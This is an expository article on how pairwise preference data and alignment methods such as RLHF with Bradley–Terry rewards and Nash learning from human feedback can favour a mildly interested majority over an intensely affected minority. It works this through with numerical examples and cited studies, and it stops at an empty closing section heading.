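# How pairwise alignment treats intense minorities and mild majorities

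## What does a pairwise win probability record, and what does it leave out?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a vast body of writing. Its developers then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who will use it, a stage they call alignment. Much of the evidence they rely on consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers pool many thousands of these picks and train the model towards the kind of response that tends to win.

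A pairwise comparison records which response someone preferred, but not how strongly. Suppose 80 people slightly prefer one kind of answer and 20 people badly need another. The count is 80 to 20, and it would be the same if the 20 also had only a slight preference. An alignment method that uses only the count has to treat the two cases alike.

### From one click to a trained model

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a project at the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each of its turns, chose the more helpful and honest of two possible replies. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, collects far fewer judgments per person. Its January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three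 each, according to Aiyer and Shao's *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026).

Some early projects asked raters to mark which response they preferred, and how strongly, on an eight-point scale. Developers then reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so some of the missing information was collected and then discarded.

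The picks then go into one pool without the raters' identities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but never reaches the model trained on it, most obviously who the rater was. With enough data, the pool gives a win probability for each pair of responses, which is the chance that a randomly drawn rater, shown both, picks the first. Most of the methods reviewed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) take these probabilities as their only input about what people want. Many prominent deployments keep only the majority vote among the raters of each pair, so an 80–20 split enters training as if everyone had agreed.

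The standard way to use the pool is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response y a single score, and they assume that picks follow the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed picks most likely. Developers then treat the language model as a policy π, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and train it to maximise

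average score under π − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy π_ref, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. When λ is small, a narrow lead in score can shift a large share of the model's output. Halpern and colleagues warn that training can therefore magnify errors that looked minor in the original scores.

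Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a preference model instead of scores. The model takes both responses at once and returns the win probability. NLHF then trains towards a policy that no other policy beats on average, usually with a KL penalty. A preference model can represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which a list of scores cannot. Munos and colleagues argue that such a model can capture any property of human preferences to the extent that the training data contain it. But if raters only pick their favourite each time, the data do not show how strong their preferences are.

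### Utility, intensity and the Pell Grant example

Researchers describe what the votes leave out by assuming that each person has a utility for each response, u(y), a number for how good that response is for them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put every utility between 0 and 1. The sign of the difference u(y) − u(y′) shows which response the person prefers, and its size is the preference intensity. Average utility, or utilitarian welfare, is the mean of u(y) over everyone in the population.

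Win probability is also a mean over everyone, but a mean of something else:

P(y beats y′) = average over people of F(u(y) − u(y′)).

The choice rule F turns a person's gap into their chance of picking y. For someone who always picks their favourite, F is 1 when the gap is positive and 0 when it is negative, whatever its size.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a chatbot to guide high school students through college admissions and asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers (80% in one version) come from high-income families and would rather read about something else. RLHF on the customers' feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. The majority gains a little, while the low-income students lose information about how to afford college.

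Suppose 80% of people get utility 0.05 from response M and 0 from response N, while the other 20% get 0 from M and 1 from N. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, M wins 80% of comparisons. But M's average utility is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, while N's is 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is five times as high.

If the minority's utility for N fell from 1 to 0.05, they would care exactly as little as the majority does.

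| 80/20 population | Majority's gap | Minority's gap | M's win probability | Average utility of M | Average utility of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense minority | 0.05 | 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Mild minority | 0.05 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.01 |

M is now the better response, although no one's vote has changed. A method that always follows the majority is right about the second population but wrong about the first, while one that leans towards minorities can make the reverse mistake. The win probabilities don't show which population they came from.

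N has the higher average when 0.2 times the minority's gap exceeds 0.04, so the gap must exceed 0.2. This threshold is four times the majority's gap because the majority is four times as large. In general, when two groups have opposite preferences, the minority's response is better on average if the minority's intensity exceeds the majority's by a larger factor than the majority outnumbers the minority. If everyone picks their favourite, we can calculate the ratio of the group sizes exactly from the votes, but not the ratio of their intensities.

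*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives a starker example on a wider utility scale. Nine people in ten slightly prefer a response that the tenth finds offensive. The utility gap between the two responses is 0.5 for each person in the majority and 10.5 for each person in the minority. The minority's gap is 21 times as large, but the majority has only 9 times as many people, so the inoffensive response has the higher average utility.

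Calling that response "better" means judging it by average utility, which is a substantive choice. Shirali and colleagues use this measure, but they describe the choice between measures as more a social and policy question than a technical one.

### Why more votes do not help

Collecting more data would not help, because the two 80/20 populations produce the same win probability after ten votes or ten billion. A different choice rule would help. If people chose at random, picking their favourite with probability F(gap) = ½ + gap/2, someone with a gap of 1 would always pick their favourite, and someone with a gap of 0.05 would do so only 52.5% of the time. In the population with the intense minority, M would then win 0.8 × 52.5% + 0.2 × 0% = 42% of comparisons and lose to N, consistent with its lower average utility. With the mild minority, M would win 51.5%. Under a linear rule, the average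 choice probability tracks the average gap, so counting votes amounts to adding up utilities. Gölz and colleagues trace the idea to an earlier voting model by Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which each person votes for an option with probability equal to their utility for it.

Nothing suggests that people choose by a linear rule, and under any other rule the win probability does not determine the average utility gap. Suppose F, which converts a person's utility gap between two responses into their probability of choosing the first, rises smoothly but is not a straight line. If half of a population has gap a and the other half has gap b, the win probability is the average of F(a) and F(b). A second population in which everyone has the same gap c, chosen so that F(c) equals that average, has the same win probability. If F were straight, c would be the midpoint of a and b, and the two populations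 would have the same average gap. Because F bends, c differs from the midpoint for some values of a and b, and the average gaps then differ although the win probabilities agree. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that, unless the choice rule is linear, win probabilities cannot reliably identify the response with the highest average utility, even for one prompt with two responses.

Researchers reached this result in steps. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved it for raters who always pick their favourite. For any deterministic learning procedure, there is some population for which its ranking differs from the ranking by average utility, however many comparisons it receives. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) extended the impossibility to raters who choose noisily according to Bradley–Terry, and showed that the learned scores can be arbitrarily far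 from the true averages even with two raters and two responses. Shirali and colleagues then covered every continuous choice rule and showed that no procedure using anonymous comparisons can even beat chance by a fixed margin on every population. Their setting puts no limits on utilities, which rules out the linear exception because a probability cannot keep rising linearly past 1. Aiyer and Shao described the problem in terms of a person's gap L. Collecting more single votes improves the estimate of the average of F(L), but the quantity of interest is the average of L, and the two can favour opposite responses.

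These worst-case results show that some populations defeat any procedure, not that majorities usually choose badly. If utilities are confined to a fixed range and raters choose noisily, there is a limit to how much average utility the best methods can lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, except for some unusual distributions, pooled comparisons rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because opinions about the grant range from mild boredom to acute need, while ordinary admissions advice presumably divides people much less. The danger is therefore greatest when one response matters enormously to a few people and the other is modestly useful to most.

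### Numbers, strength and certainty

An 80% win probability can come from how many people prefer M, how strongly they prefer it, or how reliably each of them picks it. In the 80/20 population, it is the share of people who prefer M, because everyone chooses with certainty. But M would also win 80% of comparisons if everyone preferred it by 0.05 and, through haste or inattention, picked it only four times in five. In that population, nobody would be better off with N.

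Raters' certainty about which response is better is easily mistaken for a strong preference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two pairs of responses. The responses in the first pair are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In the second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly 100% of raters would choose correctly in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Near-unanimity shows that the better response was easy to spot, but it may be only slightly better.

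Pairwise comparisons can also lose information about intensity when nobody disagrees. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with a single set of preferences, the developer's, over many prompts. One model wins on two prompts out of three, by 0.2 each time, and the other wins on the third by 100 because it avoids a critical medical error. Counting wins selects the first model. Their impossibility theorem generalises this by showing that no procedure that receives only the direction of each preference can always find the model the developer most prefers.

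In statistical models of choice, a weak preference can produce as certain a choice as a strong one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response as having an average reward and a spread of random noise around it. Multiplying every average reward and every spread by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) has a similar result for a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. The choice probabilities in that model depend only on the product of preference strength and threshold, so a cautious person with a weak preference can choose as consistently as a hasty person with a strong one.

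*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) lists three things that votes leave out besides strength of preference: the rater's reasons, whether those reasons are any good, and whether the rater was choosing for themselves or for the public. Unlike these, strength may be partly recoverable from inconsistency in the votes, because people may well waver more over close calls than over important ones. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), common RLHF methods often pick up part of this information unintentionally.

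## Can noise in raters' choices reveal how strongly they care?

Raters who only slightly prefer one response will often pick the other, because their attention slips or a second reading brings out a different feature, and they have little reason to check. Raters with a lot at stake pick the response they prefer almost every time. Over many comparisons, votes from raters with weak preferences partly cancel out, while votes from those with strong preferences add up, so the total can show how strongly raters care even though no single vote does.

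To model this, researchers give each rater their own Bradley–Terry rule. A person with utilities u(y) and u(y′) picks y with probability

σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))).

The number β, or choice sharpness, measures how reliably a rater picks the response with the higher utility. Raters choose almost at random when β is near zero and almost always pick their favourite when it is very large. Gölz and colleagues, who call β the temperature, study alignment under this rule with one β for the whole population.

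### The 80/20 population with hesitant raters

In the 80/20 population, the majority's gap is 0.05 in favour of M and the minority's gap is 1 in favour of N, so

P(M beats N) = 0.8σ(0.05β) + 0.2σ(−β).

With 100 people and β = 5, each member of the majority picks M 56% of the time, so the 80 of them cast about 45 votes for M and 35 for N. The 20 people in the minority cast nearly all their votes for N, which wins by 55 to 45. If the minority cared as little as the majority, M would win by 54 to 46. The two populations now produce different vote totals, whereas their totals were identical when everyone always picked their favourite.

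| β | Majority member picks M | Minority member picks N | M's win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 73.1% | 46.4% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 99.3% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 62.2% | over 99.9% | 49.8% |
| 20 | 73.1% | over 99.9% | 58.5% |
| 100 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 79.5% |

The mild majority wins only when β is above about 10.2. At that level the minority almost always picks N, so M needs half of all votes from the majority alone. The break-even point is where 0.8σ(0.05β) = 0.5, or σ(0.05β) = 0.625, which gives β = ln(5/3)/0.05 ≈ 10.2. This figure depends on the utility scale, since doubling every utility and halving β leaves the votes unchanged. On any scale, M wins once the people who mildly prefer it pick it more than five times in eight.

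Small β works because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero, where σ(t) ≈ ½ + t/4. Averaging over people then gives

P(M beats N) ≈ ½ + (β/4) × (average utility of M − average utility of N).

The difference in average utility is 0.04 − 0.20 = −0.16, so at β = 1 the approximation gives 46.0%, close to the exact 46.4%. For any population in which the two averages differ, a small enough β makes the response with the higher average win. But the margin also shrinks as β approaches 0. At β = 0.1, M gets 49.6% of votes, and N's lead would exceed two standard errors only after about 63,000 votes, compared with about 420 at β = 5. As β grows very large, the curve becomes a step from 0 to 1, and M's win probability approaches 80%, the share of raters who prefer M.

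### Why a vital preference counts as about one vote

Between those extremes the curve flattens, an effect known as saturation. At β = 10, a member of the minority with a gap of 1 picks N more than 99.9% of the time. Halving the gap lowers that only to 99.3%, so it changes few votes and moves the threshold only from 10.2 to 10.1. Multiplying the gap by a thousand would add almost no votes for N, because the minority already picks it nearly every time.

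The majority's small gap lies on the steep part of the curve. At β = 10, it raises each majority member's chance of picking M about 12 points above 50%, while the minority's gap raises each minority member's chance of picking N by 50 points. The minority's gap is 20 times as large but has only about four times the effect on each person's vote. Since the majority has four times as many people, the two groups nearly tie.

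At the threshold, the votes split evenly, although N's average utility is still five times M's. Swapping everyone's utilities for M and N would leave the split even, so no method can tell from the split which response is better. Gölz and colleagues use a similar population, with many responses instead of two, to prove that some loss of average utility is unavoidable. Their bound on the loss grows with β.

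The logistic curve flattens as the gap between two options grows, so a gap 20 times as large has at most 20 times the effect on a vote. With two opposed groups and the same β for everyone, this means that when the count favours the wrong group, it is always the group that cares less.

The voting model behind the linear choice rule has no saturation. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010), in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, designed it for cooperating machines that cannot send each other much data, such as Mars rovers choosing a joint plan. Each machine's utilities add up to 1, and it votes for each option with probability equal to its utility for that option, so an option's expected number of votes equals its total utility.

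The 80/20 population fits this scheme if each majority member has utility 0.525 for M and 0.475 for N, which keeps the gap at 0.05, and each minority member has 0 for M and 1 for N. Among 100 people, the expected vote is then 80 × 0.525 = 42 for M and 58 for N. The 16-vote difference is 100 times the difference in average utility. With two options and a million voters, a guarantee proved by Caragiannis and Procaccia implies that the winner's expected total utility is at least about 98% of the better option's.

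Designers build their rule into machines, though, and nobody instructs human raters to follow it. The rule also depends on how the utilities come to add up to 1. Simply rescaling the majority's original utilities, 0.05 and 0, would turn them into 1 and 0, which would remove the information about intensity before anyone voted. Everyone in the majority would then vote for M with certainty.

### When hesitation means something else

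The logistic calculation assumes that everyone has the same β. But a rater's choices depend only on β multiplied by the gap, so careful reading can look like intensity. Suppose the minority in the 80/20 population cares as mildly as the majority but reads carefully, with β = 20, while the majority reads hurriedly, with β = 1. M gets 46.4% of votes, the same as against an intense minority when everyone has β = 1. N wins, although M now has four times N's average utility. Expertise could have the same effect as careful reading if specialists reliably spot a small difference that other raters miss.

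In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) modify direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They replace the fixed β with a distribution learned during training, and they treat this distribution as a description of how strongly people hold their preferences. Their tests measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers and how well the trained model fits people's recorded choices. Neither test would show whether raters with a high β cared more or just chose more carefully.

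There is good evidence that the same person chooses more consistently when their preference is stronger. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025), Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries. They estimated each person's utilities from one set of pairs and used them to predict behaviour on others. People were less consistent when the two lotteries were closer in utility. Few of them seemed to be randomizing on purpose. When 221 participants in one experiment could let a coin decide, they did so in only 6% of choices.

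The exception was a pair in which one lottery was plainly better than the other, though the difference in utility was tiny. Only 4 of 103 participants in the first experiment chose inconsistently between them. The corrected spelling error that Whitfill and Slocum compare with corrected medical advice is similar, because nobody would prefer the misspelt version, however little the error matters.

Economists have a model that accounts for such cases. In He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, the chance of choosing i over j is

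F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j)),

where d measures how different the two options are and hence how hard they are to compare. They retell an old example in which a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle doesn't settle the matter, but the child instantly picks the bicycle with the bell over the same bicycle without one. The pattern also appears when there is a correct answer. In an experiment they cite, people had to pick the larger of two rectangles. They succeeded 85% of the time when the shapes were similar and 67% when the shapes differed more, although the difference in area was the same.

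Language model responses vary widely in how easily people can compare them. Two drafts that differ by one word are like the two bicycles. A blunt warning and a sympathetic conversation are more like the bicycle and the pony, and a rater who cares a lot about the choice may still waver. Under this model, inconsistent choices are weak evidence that little is at stake.

### What rating data show

Some datasets record how strongly raters prefer a response, so we can check directly whether they choose more consistently when they care more. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". The difference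 is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

These rates also roughly suggest where real raters might fall relative to the threshold. If someone picks their favourite with probability p each time, two of their choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Matching rates of 59% and 74% then correspond to p of about 0.71 and 0.85, ignoring ties. With these probabilities, if 80% of people slightly preferred M and 20% strongly preferred N, M would win about 60% of comparisons. That would be the wrong result whenever the strong preference was more than four times the slight one. Ten people are too few to establish this, but the calculation shows that raters' choices may not be noisy enough for an intense minority to prevail when it should.

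*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a larger check on the public dataset HelpSteer3. It sets aside one rater's judgment of a pair and tests whether the strength of preference reported by the other raters predicts which response that rater chose. The remaining rater agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when they reported a weak preference, and 100% of the time when they reported a middling or strong one. Stated strength therefore predicts agreement, but agreement cannot distinguish a middling preference from a strong one. The check also covers only judgments where all the other raters chose the same response. This leaves out the most divided pairs, which matter most for a conflict between a majority and a minority.

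Agreement between raters and stated strength also give different results in training. *ResponseRank* trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgments of each pair, so that comparisons with a stronger signal of preference got larger score differences. Using agreement as the signal raised accuracy on a standard test of reward models by 3.0 percentage points. Using stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The gain may have been smaller because raters report their own strength of preference unreliably and because the method could use only some of the labels.

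Information about which labels are reliable can improve a reward model regardless of how much raters care, so the better test score doesn't show that agreement measures intensity. In the 80/20 population with sharp choices, a method that treats agreement as strength of preference would infer that the majority cares strongly, when none of its members does.

Some inconsistent raters may have no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or changed their answers when the wording changed. They argue that models of noisy choice don't distinguish such answers from weak preferences. In the two datasets they examined, the inconsistency was also biased in particular directions, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's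 verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Noise that consistently favors one option does not average out. In the 80/20 population at β = 5, N wins because the majority picks M only 56% of the time. If M were longer or more confidently worded, and that raised the figure to a little over 62%, M would win. People with weak preferences are presumably the easiest to sway like this, and they make up 80% of the voters here.

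Consistency can't be measured directly in most training data because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, the data typically contain only one comparison of any two responses. A reward model has to infer how reliable a choice is from choices on similar prompts, usually by other people. In some models, comparing several responses to one prompt can help separate how strongly a rater prefers one response from how noisy the rater's choices are, if raters also report the strength of their preferences on a known scale. But in the HelpSteer3 training data that *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* examines, 22,112 of the 22,756 prompts have only one pair of responses.

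## When does a Nash equilibrium policy side with a mild majority?

Because raters' choices are noisy, the win probabilities carry some information about how intense their preferences are. But with two responses and no KL penalty, a policy trained with NLHF always gives the response that wins more than half of the comparisons, whether it wins 51% or 99% of them. It therefore sides with a mild majority whenever the response that majority prefers wins more than 50%.

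### A game between two policies

Developers who use NLHF first fit a preference model to raters' choices, then look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, as the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes.

For a single prompt, the preference model amounts to a table of win probabilities. In the 80/20 population, if everyone picks their favourite, the table is:

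| Chance that the row response beats the column response | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| M | 50% | 80% |
| N | 20% | 50% |

The diagonal entries are 50% because a response can only tie with itself.

Munos and colleagues treat this table as the payoffs of a game. Two players each choose a policy, each policy produces a response, and a random rater picks the better one. A player's payoff is the chance of winning:

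P(π beats π′) = average of P(y beats y′), where y comes from π and y′ from π′.

The two payoffs always add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Since both players have the same payoff table, there is an equilibrium in which both use the same policy π*, which wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. NLHF trains towards this policy.

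Voting theorists had studied the same solution decades earlier. Kreweras proposed, and Fishburn later developed, a rule that chooses the winner by a maximal lottery, meaning one whose odds are set so that no other lottery beats it on average. The rule uses majority margins, P(y beats y′) − P(y′ beats y), but a margin is twice the win probability minus 1, so the equilibrium is the same. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) made the connection in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* and recommended maximal lotteries as a target for alignment.

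Nobody can write out the full table for a language model, which has a practically unlimited number of possible responses. Developers approach the equilibrium by self-play instead. The policy generates responses, the preference model estimates how often each one beats an opponent's, and the update makes the more successful responses more likely. In a simple version without a penalty, the opponent is the current policy itself:

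new π(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(η · P(y beats π)),

where η is the step size. Suppose there are two responses, M's win probability is P, and the policy currently gives M with probability p. M beats the policy with probability p/2 + (1 − p)P, while N beats it with probability p(1 − P) + (1 − p)/2. The difference is P − ½, whatever p is, so each round multiplies the odds of M over N by exp(η(P − ½)).

A narrow lead therefore compounds. If M wins 51% of comparisons, η is 1 and the policy starts at 50–50, M makes up 73% of the output after 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in M's favor.

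When majority preferences form a cycle, simple self-play may circle the equilibrium without converging. Averaging all past policies would solve this, but storing many copies of a language model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD, in which the current policy plays against a blend of itself and the starting policy. They proved that, in an idealised setting, the current policy then converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty. In a summarization test judged by another language model, the best version beat an RLHF-trained model about 60% of the time. They present this as an illustration because the two methods used different learned models. A single judge's verdicts also can't show how different groups of people would fare.

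### Why a 51% majority takes everything

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority comparison. Without a KL penalty, the Nash equilibrium policy gives it all the probability.

If there is a Condorcet winner W, always giving W is the only equilibrium policy. Let π be any policy that sometimes gives another response. W has a 50% chance of winning when π also gives W, and a higher chance when π gives anything else. W therefore beats π more than half the time on average, so π cannot be an equilibrium policy. Always giving W is an equilibrium because it never loses on average to any policy.

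The proof uses only whether each win probability is above 50%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one response beats its three rivals 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, and the Nash equilibrium policy puts all its probability on that response.

The size of the stakes doesn't matter either. Suppose 51% of people get utility 0.001 from M and 0 from N, while the other 49% get 0 from M and 1 from N. If everyone picks their favourite, NLHF always gives M. M's average utility is 0.00051 and N's is 0.49, nearly a thousand times as high.

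In the 80/20 population with certain choices, NLHF also always gives M, for an average utility of 0.04 instead of 0.20.

Noisy choices can change the result. When β is below about 10.2, NLHF gives the better response whether the minority is intense or mild. At β = 1, the policy gives N every time, even though N wins only 53.6% of comparisons against M.

Just above the threshold, the policy's all-or-nothing choice works against the minority. As β increases from 10 to 10.5, M's win probability rises from 49.8% to 50.3%, so the policy switches entirely from N to M and average utility drops from 0.20 to 0.04.

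Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a language model should return the response that a majority puts first, and they cite a long-standing view of the Condorcet winner as a consensus choice. Comparisons alone give no reason to overrule the larger group. Halpern and colleagues also report that, with noisy raters, NLHF's worst-case loss of average utility is close to the smallest possible. Still, "consensus" is a poor description of a 51–49 split, especially when the 49% have far more to lose.

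### What the KL penalty changes

In practice developers usually keep a KL penalty, with a weight τ that plays the same role as λ in RLHF. Each player now pays for moving away from the starting policy, so the first player's payoff becomes

P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe it with an equation that is equivalent to

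π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(P(y beats π*) / τ).

With two responses, M's chance of beating π* again exceeds N's by P − ½. Dividing the expression for M by the one for N gives

π*(M) / π*(N) = π_ref(M) / π_ref(N) × exp((P − ½) / τ).

Training multiplies the starting odds of M over N by a factor that depends only on M's win probability and the weight of the penalty. The table shows the results for the 80/20 population when choices are certain and the starting model gives M and N equally often.

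| Penalty weight τ | Chance of M | Average utility, intense minority | Average utility, mild minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 0.120 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 57.4% | 0.108 | 0.027 |
| 0.3 | 73.1% | 0.083 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The chance of M is the same for both populations because the head count is the same. If the minority is intense, a heavier penalty raises average utility, but only by undoing some of the training, and the untrained model would do even better. If the minority is mild, the same penalty lowers average utility.

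How often the trained model gives the minority's answer, N, also depends on the starting model. With 80% of votes for M and τ = 0.1, a model that initially gives N 99% of the time still gives it 83% of the time after training. One that initially gives N 1% of the time gives it about once in 2,000 answers after training. N remains common in the first case because the starting model already favoured it. The formula does not account for how much anyone needs N.

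With noisy raters, intensity can affect the result only by changing P. At β = 5, M wins 45.1% of comparisons, so without a penalty the policy would always give N. With τ = 0.1 and a starting policy that gives M and N equally often, it still gives M 38% of the time, because the penalty pulls the policy toward its starting point whether the comparisons favor the right response or the wrong one.

### Newer versions of the game

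Most work on NLHF in 2025 and 2026 has concerned how to reach the equilibrium. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards self-play methods that update the policy directly, some of which no longer need to estimate each response's win rate. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that, after an initial phase, one such method converges quickly to an equilibrium of the original game, with no penalty added. The guarantee holds only if the game has an equilibrium that gives every response some probability, which rules out any case with a Condorcet winner. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to models that generate images.

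Nan and colleagues also point out that self-play may never test a good response that the starting model rarely gives, because it compares the responses that the policy tends to generate. This could matter for minorities. In a worst case they construct, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to e^(1/(4τ)), which is about 12 at τ = 0.1 and 72 billion at τ = 0.01. They add a second policy that seeks out poorly tested comparisons. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, a practical version did better than the RLHF and NLHF methods they compared it with. Better exploration would get a neglected response into the comparisons, but more people would still have to prefer it to the alternative for it to win.

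Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization, another variant, pits a policy against several opponents and averages its win rates. Cai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that the ordinary NLHF policy is still an equilibrium of that game.

Horwitz and colleagues say that earlier methods in this line all optimize the average pairwise win rate. A response that some people strongly prefer and others strongly reject can therefore score the same as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. Their method replaces the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, but still calculates those outcomes from win probabilities.

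### When the equilibrium mixes responses

Munos and colleagues argue that NLHF can reflect the diversity of human preferences better than a reward model. They imagine three groups and three responses, A, B and C. One group prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and the third prefers C to A. Each group is evenly split on every other pair. Majorities therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so there is no Condorcet winner. If the groups are equal in size, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time, whereas a policy trained on a reward model can end up always giving the same response if the group sizes differ slightly.

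The probabilities in such a circle depend on the margins. To be in equilibrium, A must break even against the policy, so what it gains against B must equal what it loses against C:

π(B) × (A's lead over B) = π(C) × (C's lead over A).

The same reasoning applies to B and C. Each response's probability is therefore proportional to the lead between the *other two*.

This produces odd results when the groups differ in size. Suppose the group that prefers C to A makes up 24% of people and the other two make up 38% each. In the equilibrium, A and C each have a probability of 38% and B has 24%. C is more probable than B even though C's supporters are the smallest group. As Munos and colleagues say, the mixture changes smoothly as the groups change size, but its proportions do not match the groups' sizes.

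Nor do they match anyone's stakes. Suppose people have the following utilities and always pick the response they prefer:

| Share of people | Ranking | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A, B, C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 35% | B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 20% | C, A, B | 0.005 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average utility | | 0.046 | 0.373 | 0.020 |
| Equilibrium probability | | 60% | 10% | 30% |

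A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 80 to 20, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The Nash equilibrium policy chooses C 30% of the time and B only 10% of the time, even though the 20% of people who put C first hardly care and the 35% who put B first care a great deal. Its average utility is about 0.07, less than a fifth of the average utility of always choosing B. The probabilities would stay the same if the people who favour B became nearly indifferent and those who favour C became desperate, as long as nobody changed their ranking.

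Liu and colleagues proved that, when no pair of responses is exactly tied, the NLHF equilibrium mixes responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner, and that any mixture contains at least three responses. With only two responses, an unpenalized equilibrium always gives the one the majority prefers, unless the vote is exactly even. For three responses, they divided a population at random among the six possible rankings and found a majority cycle in about 6% of cases. In nearly all the others, the equilibrium would always give the same response.

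Cycles become more common as the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues study a model in which each response has a weight within a fixed range. Each rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to these weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. With a fixed number of raters, the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as responses are added. Quadrupling the number of responses cuts this chance to roughly half its previous value with three raters, and to about a quarter with many. They conclude that NLHF can preserve minority preferences even without a penalty.

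Their result is weaker support for minorities than it sounds. All the raters in the model draw their rankings from the same distribution, so they disagree by chance and do not form groups with lasting differences. The result also depends on the order of the limits. If the number of responses is fixed and the number of raters grows, the share of raters who prefer one response to another approaches the first response's weight divided by the sum of both responses' weights. The response with the largest weight then beats each of the others, and the equilibrium policy always chooses it. Language models have a vast number of possible responses, but developers also pool choices from many raters, so it isn't obvious which limit is closer to practice.

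Even when the equilibrium mixes responses, it may mix only responses the majority favours. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, responses fall into tiers, where every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one. Each tier is a single response or a cycle, and the equilibrium uses only the top tier. Suppose there are ten wordings of M and ten of N, and the 80% prefer every wording of M to every wording of N. Majority preferences among the wordings of M may well form a cycle, in which case the policy will vary its wording, but it will never give N.

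Drawing several responses from the policy and letting each user choose may not help either. Cai and Zheng proved that, for some populations, the NLHF policy cannot guarantee much more than a 50% win rate against a single rival response, however many responses it draws, because it may draw the same one every time. If M is ordinary admissions advice and N explains the Pell Grant, a low-income student could ask for ten answers and get M ten times.

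## When does a Bradley–Terry reward side with a mild majority?

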